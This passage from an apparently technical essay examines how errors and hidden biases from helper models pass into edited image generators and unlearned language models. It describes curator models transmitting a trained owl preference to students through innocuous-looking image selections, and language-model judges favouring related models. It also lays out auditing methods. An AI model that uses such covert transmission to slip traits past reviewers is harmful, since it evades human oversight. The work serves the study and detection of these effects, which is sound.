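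In all these experiments, though, the researchers built the trait into the selection score, whereas a quality filter with an accidental bias does not search for examples that express that bias. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, came closer to ordinary curation. They made eight nearly identical versions of each of 8,000 photographs by slightly changing the crop, brightness, colour and compression. A curator model then chose the version that made the photograph's existing caption most likely. Some curators had learned to prefer owls, but the scoring rule did not involve owls.

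Students trained on those choices became more likely to pick the owl from a list of eight animals. Qwen3-VL picked the owl 39.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% after training on a neutral curator's choices. In three other models, the difference was only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. In 235 of 240 comparisons, the student preferred owls more strongly than students trained on random selections did, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A reviewer could not have found the cause by looking at the pictures one at a time.

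The experiment still differs greatly from everyday filtering. Kim and colleagues trained the owl preference into their curators and did not test biases that arise naturally. Owl answers did not rise consistently when the question had no list of animals. Four tests used a curator and student that started from different models, and none of these tests met the researchers' standard for transfer.

The owl share also rose most in the model that already chose owls often. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, interpret such effects as amplifying tendencies the student already had. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that the helper transmits something new. But the change still counts as inherited under the counterfactual definition, because it would not have happened with a neutral curator. The student's existing tendencies affect the size of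 the inherited error.

### When evaluation catches the fault

Developers can do more to make the fourth premise false than any of the others, because when they find a fault they can change the list and repeat the edit. But a test finds only the faults it covers. If an edit damages one of a target's 50 neighbours and the test includes five of them chosen at random, the developer has a 10% chance of noticing the damage.

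General tests can miss even a large difference between two maps. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested classification from a single labelled picture, the uncorrected teacher also produced most of the improvement. The corrected teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, but usually only slightly, so a developer who ran only this test could easily have chosen the wrong teacher.

In a more specific test, the researchers compared two versions of the same student, one from the corrected teacher and one from the uncorrected teacher. They took the 200 pairs of images on which the two versions differed most and asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were in content. These ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the judgments of the student from the corrected teacher and −0.12 with those of the other student, which seemed to separate pictures of the same object by superficial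 features, such as whether they were in colour or black and white.

Tests that come from the helper can also hide the damage its errors cause. If CRCE used the overly broad "equine" as a test entry for "horse", a generator that could no longer draw zebras would get a better score.

### An experiment that would isolate inheritance

The most direct test is to run the same edit with a correct map and a deliberately wrong one. For the English springer, people could write the correct lists and check them against the damage graph. The wrong version would swap some entries, for example by moving "English setter" to the erase list and "springer spaniel" to the keep list. Swapping keeps the lists the same length, and the total weights should also stay the same, because changing the balance between erasing and keeping can itself change the result.

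Two more versions would make the results easier to interpret. One is the helper's actual map, which would show how much harm its real mistakes do. The other is a second correct map, written independently by different people, which would show how much the results vary even when the map is correct. Kim and colleagues used a second neutral curator for the same purpose. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly matches its conditions by giving a biased teacher and a control teacher the same images and starting both students from the same model.

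If the generator follows the map, the edit should damage the setter when it is on the wrong list, and the setter should recover when it returns to the right one, while distant concepts stay about the same. The damage should also increase as more entries move. If the generator's own associations matter more, all four versions should harm roughly the same concepts. Repeating the test with another algorithm and another generator would show how much the result depends on each.

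The experiment is manageable in size. Four maps with five random seeds each require 20 edits. Testing NetFive's 25 concepts with 500 images per concept for each edit would take 250,000 images, fewer than the original damage graph required. A developer could start with fewer seeds, but leaving out the helper's actual map would be a mistake, because the deliberately wrong map can only show that a generator follows bad instructions, and a helper may rarely give instructions that bad.

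## How to audit an edit that a helper guided

Few developers can run a controlled experiment for every edit, and they rarely have a correct map to compare with the helper's. They can still look for inherited errors in five steps:

| Step | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record every judgment the helper made | Contradictions, duplicates and the entry behind a known fault | Wrong judgments that are consistent with each other |
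| Have people check a random sample | Wrong entries | Missing entries |
| Repeat the edit with another helper, a fixed rule and a shuffled map | Faults that depend on this helper's choices | Mistakes that several helpers share |
| Measure damage to concepts the helper never named | Harm to neighbours the helper overlooked | Harm outside the sample |
| Use a judge unrelated to the helper and the edited model | Scores that are too high because the models are related | Mistakes that most judges make |

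The first two steps need no new edits, so a developer can complete them before changing the model.

### Recording the helper's judgments

The record should include the helper's exact version, its instructions, its raw answers and every candidate that a later filter rejected. Companies often update a chatbot without changing its name, so a developer who doesn't save the answers may not be able to get them again. The rejected candidates help locate the source of a fault, such as SELECT's repeated choice of Lupita Nyong'o as an anchor.

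A simple program can search the record for expressions that are on both the erase list and the keep list, targets that also serve as anchors for other targets, and ratings that repeat in the same order. It can't check whether a consistent entry is correct. For example, it won't flag "Welsh springer spaniel", which is a different breed, if the name appears only on the erase list for the English springer.

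### How many entries people should check

If a share p of the entries is wrong, the chance that n random checks include at least one wrong entry is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 2% of entries wrong, each check has a 98% chance of landing on a correct one. The chance that all 149 checks do so is 0.98^149, or about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Rarer errors need more checks:

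| Share of entries that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If reviewers find no errors in 149 checks, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. For other small error rates, the number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the rate. This number hardly depends on the length of the list, so 149 checks work about as well for three million entries as for the 3,000 that CRCE would need for a hundred targets. Even after 149 checks with no errors, a list of 3,000 entries could still contain nearly 60 errors.

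The calculation assumes that reviewers pick individual entries at random. Reviewing the complete lists for five targets also covers 150 entries, but it can be much less effective. If all 60 wrong entries belong to four of the hundred targets, five randomly chosen targets have only a 19% chance of including any of those four.

Reviewers also have to recognise an error when they see it. If they notice only 70% of wrong entries, their chance of finding at least one in 149 checks falls from 95% to 88%, and they need 213 checks to bring it back to 95%.

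### Why a sample does not reveal omissions

Reviewers draw the sample from what the helper wrote, so all 149 entries could be correct even if the helper had missed half of the target's neighbours.

To estimate the omissions, someone has to write a second list without looking at the first. Suppose the helper lists 12 close relatives of a dog breed, a person lists 10, and 8 breeds are on both lists. The helper found 80% of the person's breeds. If it also found 80% of all close relatives, there are 12/0.8 = 15 in total and it missed about three. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Here the estimate of omissions is probably too low, because people and language models both tend to remember well-known breeds and forget obscure ones.

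Omissions are easier to find when the helper is a quality filter, because the rejected pages still exist. Reviewers can sample them and count how many the filter should have kept.

### Repeating the edit with different lists

The next step is to repeat the edit with different lists but the same algorithm and settings. Each list needs runs with several random seeds, because a difference between two lists means little if two runs with the same list differ at least as much.

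The most obvious replacement is a list from another helper. If switching helpers prevents the damage to the English setter, the first helper's choices probably caused it. If the setter is damaged with both lists, the generator may link the two breeds, or both helpers may have made the same mistake. Agreement between helpers is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes.

To check whether the helper was worth using, the developer can compare its edit with one guided by a fixed rule, such as "use the next broader category". If the rule works equally well, the developer can drop the helper and avoid its errors.

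A shuffled map gives each target the anchor and keep list that the helper wrote for a different target. Each target's erase list should stay the same, because another target's erase list would delete something else. If the springer's edit works just as well with the garbage truck's keep list, the helper's judgment about which dogs to protect contributed little. If the edit works worse, that judgment matters, but it may still be wrong.

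### People's anchors and GPT-5.3's

*Differential Vector Erasure* includes a small comparison between a rule and a helper. The method leaves the weights of the image generator Flux unchanged and steers it away from the target while it makes each image. People chose anchors for 12 objects by a fixed rule: use the broader category if there is a clear one, and otherwise a similar but distinct concept. GPT-5.3 then chose its own anchors, with much the same rule in its instructions. An image classifier, ResNet-50, judged the results:

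| Anchors | Images still recognised as the target (%) | Images of other objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Chosen by people with the rule | 3.3 | 86.3 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.3 | 6.7 | 85.9 |

The target was still recognisable in 16 of 240 images with GPT-5.3's anchors and in 8 with the other version's, at 20 images per object. This difference could be due to chance. Five of the 12 anchors, such as "fruit" for "banana", were the same in both versions, so the comparison depends on the other seven. For "French horn", the target was recognisable in 5 of 20 images with GPT-5.3's "brass instrument" and in 1 with the broader "instrument". For "gas pump", it was recognisable in none with GPT-5.3's "vending machine" and in 2 with "pump".

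The helper therefore brought no clear benefit over the rule, though it did save people from choosing the anchors. GPT-5.3 oddly redirected "English springer" to "cat" instead of "dog", probably because its instructions gave "cat" as a good anchor for "dog". This could easily harm the edited model's handling of other dogs, but the test could not detect such harm because the springer was the only dog among the 12 objects.

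### Testing concepts the helper never named

A developer could choose test concepts at random from a large vocabulary, such as ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The sampling formula applies here too, so if an edit damages 2% of all concepts, a random sample of 149 will probably include at least one damaged concept. But damage is often local. If an edit harms only four of the 1,000 classes, a random sample of 149 has only a 48% chance of including at least one of them. The test therefore also needs to include the concepts closest to the target in the edited model itself and, for a chatbot, questions with the same form as the forgotten ones.

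An audit should report results for close and distant concepts separately, because an average can hide most of the damage to close ones. When Peleg and colleagues used the method JensUn to make a Llama model forget Steve Jobs's medical history, the model's average score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell only from 62.8% to 60.3%, but its score on the closest topics fell from 52.0% to 36.0%.

The edited model's score on the forgotten questions fell from 88% to 4%, but its gibberish rate rose from 0.2% to 90.2%. An audit that checks only whether the old answer is gone would miss the gibberish and rate the forgetting as excellent.

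An edit can damage knowledge that a developer wouldn't think to protect. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* generates test questions both near the forgotten material and in broader areas where the edited model might fail. In the worst case, the edited model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of these questions, although the original model could answer them. Because the method looks for likely failures, that figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter one.

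### Tests that a language model plans

Writing these tests by hand takes time, so researchers have begun to automate it. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool for this. The tool asks a language model three times for ten concepts near the target and merges the answers. The model then ranks the merged list by similarity to the target three times, starting from a different random order each time, and the tool keeps the ten concepts with the best average rank. It then compares 30 images of each concept from the original generator with 30 from the edited one.

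When Yeats and colleagues erased "Formula 1 car", the concepts that the language model ranked as most similar tended to change most. More capable language models tended to predict the damage better. This is encouraging, but each ranking covered only ten concepts, so a rank correlation weaker than about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. The language model also chose all ten, so the test could not detect damage to similar concepts that it missed.

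The tool also generates misspellings and indirect descriptions of the target. After Yeats and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse with ESD, each of these prompts produced him more often than his name did, half of them by about 30 percentage points.

Mahan, Yeats and colleagues developed the tool further in *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge*. The paper appeared in CVF's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026), a collection of workshop papers from the computer vision conference CVPR. The new version, autoeval-unlearning, also tests chatbots. A language model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, lists the target's siblings, attributes, instances and broader categories, and things that often appear with the target. The model then answers yes-or-no questions to decide which attributes belong only to the target.

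The tests on chatbots covered eight targets. After 15 passes through the training data, gradient ascent had reduced the scores for every type of related concept almost to zero. When Mahan and colleagues used the gentler method NPO on Llama-3.1-8B and added the siblings to the retain set, scores for the other related concepts fell only a little and scores for the siblings rose slightly. However, the model also forgot less of the target.

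For image generators, the keep list contained the siblings and the erase list contained the unique attributes. These lists were generated separately from the test lists, so the edit was not trained directly on the test. But if the same language model writes the lists for editing and testing, it will probably overlook some of the same siblings in both.

### Errors in the published test plans

Test plans need checking too, because some published ones contain near-duplicates. The ten siblings of Star Wars include both "Stargate SG-1" and "Sci-fi Stargate", even though the tool has a step for removing duplicates. *Stargate SG-1* is a television series in the Stargate franchise, so the franchise makes up 20% of the sibling score instead of 11%. The siblings of Harry Potter include both "His Dark Materials" and "The Golden Compass", the American title of that series' first book. A program that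 looks for identical entries would miss both pairs, but a reviewer who knows the subjects would notice them quickly.

A more serious problem with the Harry Potter plan is that two of its lists overlap. "Hogwarts", "Hermione Granger", "Gryffindor" and "Quidditch" are listed both as attributes unique to Harry Potter and as separate things that appear alongside him. If an edited model can no longer draw Hogwarts, that would count as success under the first list and collateral damage under the second, so the developer has to decide before the test which it is.

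Omissions are harder to see. The plans for Star Wars, Harry Potter and Mickey Mouse contain no synonyms. Eight of the 12 printed captions meant to bring Harry Potter back contain his name, so they mostly test longer prompts rather than indirect descriptions. Mahan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool depends on its language model and may work poorly on specialised terms, such as medical ones.

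### Building questions from the documents

When the forget set consists of documents, a developer can avoid relying on a language model's memory. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, present LUCID, which builds its test questions from the documents in three stages:

1. A model called REBEL extracts facts as triples, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). Together the triples form a knowledge graph, a network of people and things joined by their relationships.
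2. LUCID removes every triple that also appears in the retain set, because the edited model should still know it.
3. The language model DeepSeek-V3 writes about four questions for each remaining fact, using both the triple and the passage it came from.

Jiang and colleagues applied LUCID to MUSE, an unlearning benchmark with one test on news and one on books. LUCID produced 69,609 questions for the news and 111,855 for the books. MUSE uses only 100 questions, which covered at most 0.78% of the facts LUCID had extracted from the news and 7.11% of those from the books. Of the 2,922 book facts that MUSE covered, all but 473 were also in the retain set, so the model was supposed to remember most of them.

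Unlearning looks much less successful on the larger test. The table shows how many news questions a Llama model answered correctly before and after gradient ascent that penalised changes to its behaviour on the retain set. A second model classified each answer by whether it implied the correct one.

| | MUSE's questions | LUCID's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19 | 23,605 |
| After unlearning | 3 | 21,650 |
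| Reduction | 84% | 8% |

A stricter measure, which requires all the words of the correct answer, gives reductions of 45% with MUSE and 21% with LUCID. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that LUCID finds about a thousand times as many cases of remembered knowledge. But LUCID also uses nearly 700 times as many questions, so the reductions are more informative than the counts.

Removing shared facts cut the number of news questions by 45% and the cases of remembered knowledge by even more, 58–59%. Without this stage, a developer would wrongly count the model as failing to forget many facts that it was right to remember. However, LUCID removes only exact matches, so it keeps a shared fact if REBEL worded it differently in the two sets.

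LUCID's questions need checking too. When people reviewed samples from 100 passages of each type, only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. The answers were more accurate, at 91% and 84%, probably because DeepSeek also had the original passage. If the sample is typical, about 6,000 of the news questions still have faulty answers. LUCID also has no questions about facts that REBEL failed to extract, and it tests only whether the model forgot the target, so a developer needs other tests to check whether the edit damaged anything else.

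### Circular tests of image generators

An evaluation is circular when the models that guided an edit also judge the result, and the evaluation of SELECT is partly circular. DeepSeek proposes the neighbours that the edit protects, and a language model also writes the three to five neighbours that Zhang and colleagues use to test for damage. If the lists overlap, the test partly measures damage to concepts that SELECT explicitly protected, whereas the edits with fixed anchors protected random objects. SELECT kept only 0.9 percentage points more of the nearby concepts than the fixed anchor "ground" did, so an overlap could explain that advantage. To avoid this, people could write the test list and remove every protected concept from it.

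The judge is also related to the edited model. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to recognise objects in images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, which has a CLIP text encoder. If CLIP confuses two dog breeds, the generator may draw the wrong one, and CLIP may then label it as the right one.

This circularity doesn't invalidate SELECT's main result, because a shared mistake is unlikely to explain its large advantage over "ground" in removing targets. Zhang and colleagues also used a separate face detector for celebrities. Circularity matters most for small differences between close neighbours, where the two models are most likely to make the same mistake.

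An independent judge can still be inaccurate. ResNet-50, the judge in *Differential Vector Erasure*, doesn't share Flux's text encoders, but before any erasure it recognised only 30% of the cassette players and 65% of the English springers. It can't reliably measure damage to cassette players, because it fails to recognise most of them in undamaged images. Developers should therefore test the judge on the original model's images first.

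According to *TILDE* (2026), ordinary classifiers recognize only a fixed set of classes and become less accurate on generated images, whose lighting and backgrounds can look unnatural. *TILDE* instead uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge about 60 concepts, with 20 prompts per concept and 8 images per prompt, or roughly 10,000 images for each edited model. A vision-language model can judge almost any concept a developer can name, but the developer still has to check whether that model is related to the helper.

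### Judges that favour related models

Related models are a particular concern when the helper writes text that the edited model trains on, such as refusals or replacement biographies. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that language models can overrate a student model that learned from a teacher related to them. In the paper, two models are related if they are the same model, if one developed from the other or learned from its output, or if they belong to the same family.

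They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other. The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. Suppose two students each win 60% of comparisons when their own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so the score is 20%. The results, averaged over two benchmarks, were:

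| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The bias was large in both pairs with Gemini but almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama, possibly because those two have similar preferences. The score compares two judges with each other, so it can't detect a bias they share. A near-zero score therefore doesn't prove that either judge is fair.

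The bias increased with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and was strongest in the smallest students. A list of anchors contains much less of the helper's writing style than thousands of written answers, so edits that use only lists are probably less exposed to this bias. In the Harry Potter experiment, GPT-4 was the helper and also the judge during tuning.

A judge can also favour its own family when no training connects the models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from those families, in 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so high support from Qwen's judge doesn't by itself show bias. That judge gave them 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for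 Yi and 8.4 for Gemma. The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues took people's preferences into account.

One likely cause is familiarity, since judges predicted text from their own family more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused it. Replacing a panel balanced across the four families with other panels changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

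The order of the answers was an even bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, a judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. A developer who compares two edits should therefore show the judge each pair in both orders and count the result as a tie if the winner changes.

Using several judges from different model families reduces the influence of any one judge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) scores the same 12 unlearning methods with GPT-4o-mini and with two models that test whether one text implies another. If the judges rank the edits differently, the developer shouldn't rely on a small advantage in one judge's scores.

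Even an unrelated judge may be inaccurate, so people need to score some of the answers too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* calibrates its language-model judges against human evaluations for this reason. At least two people should score each of these answers, because people also disagree. Awuni and colleagues kept the ratings of two researchers, who gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 comparisons. The panel of language models matched their verdict on 57.1% of those 266, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.
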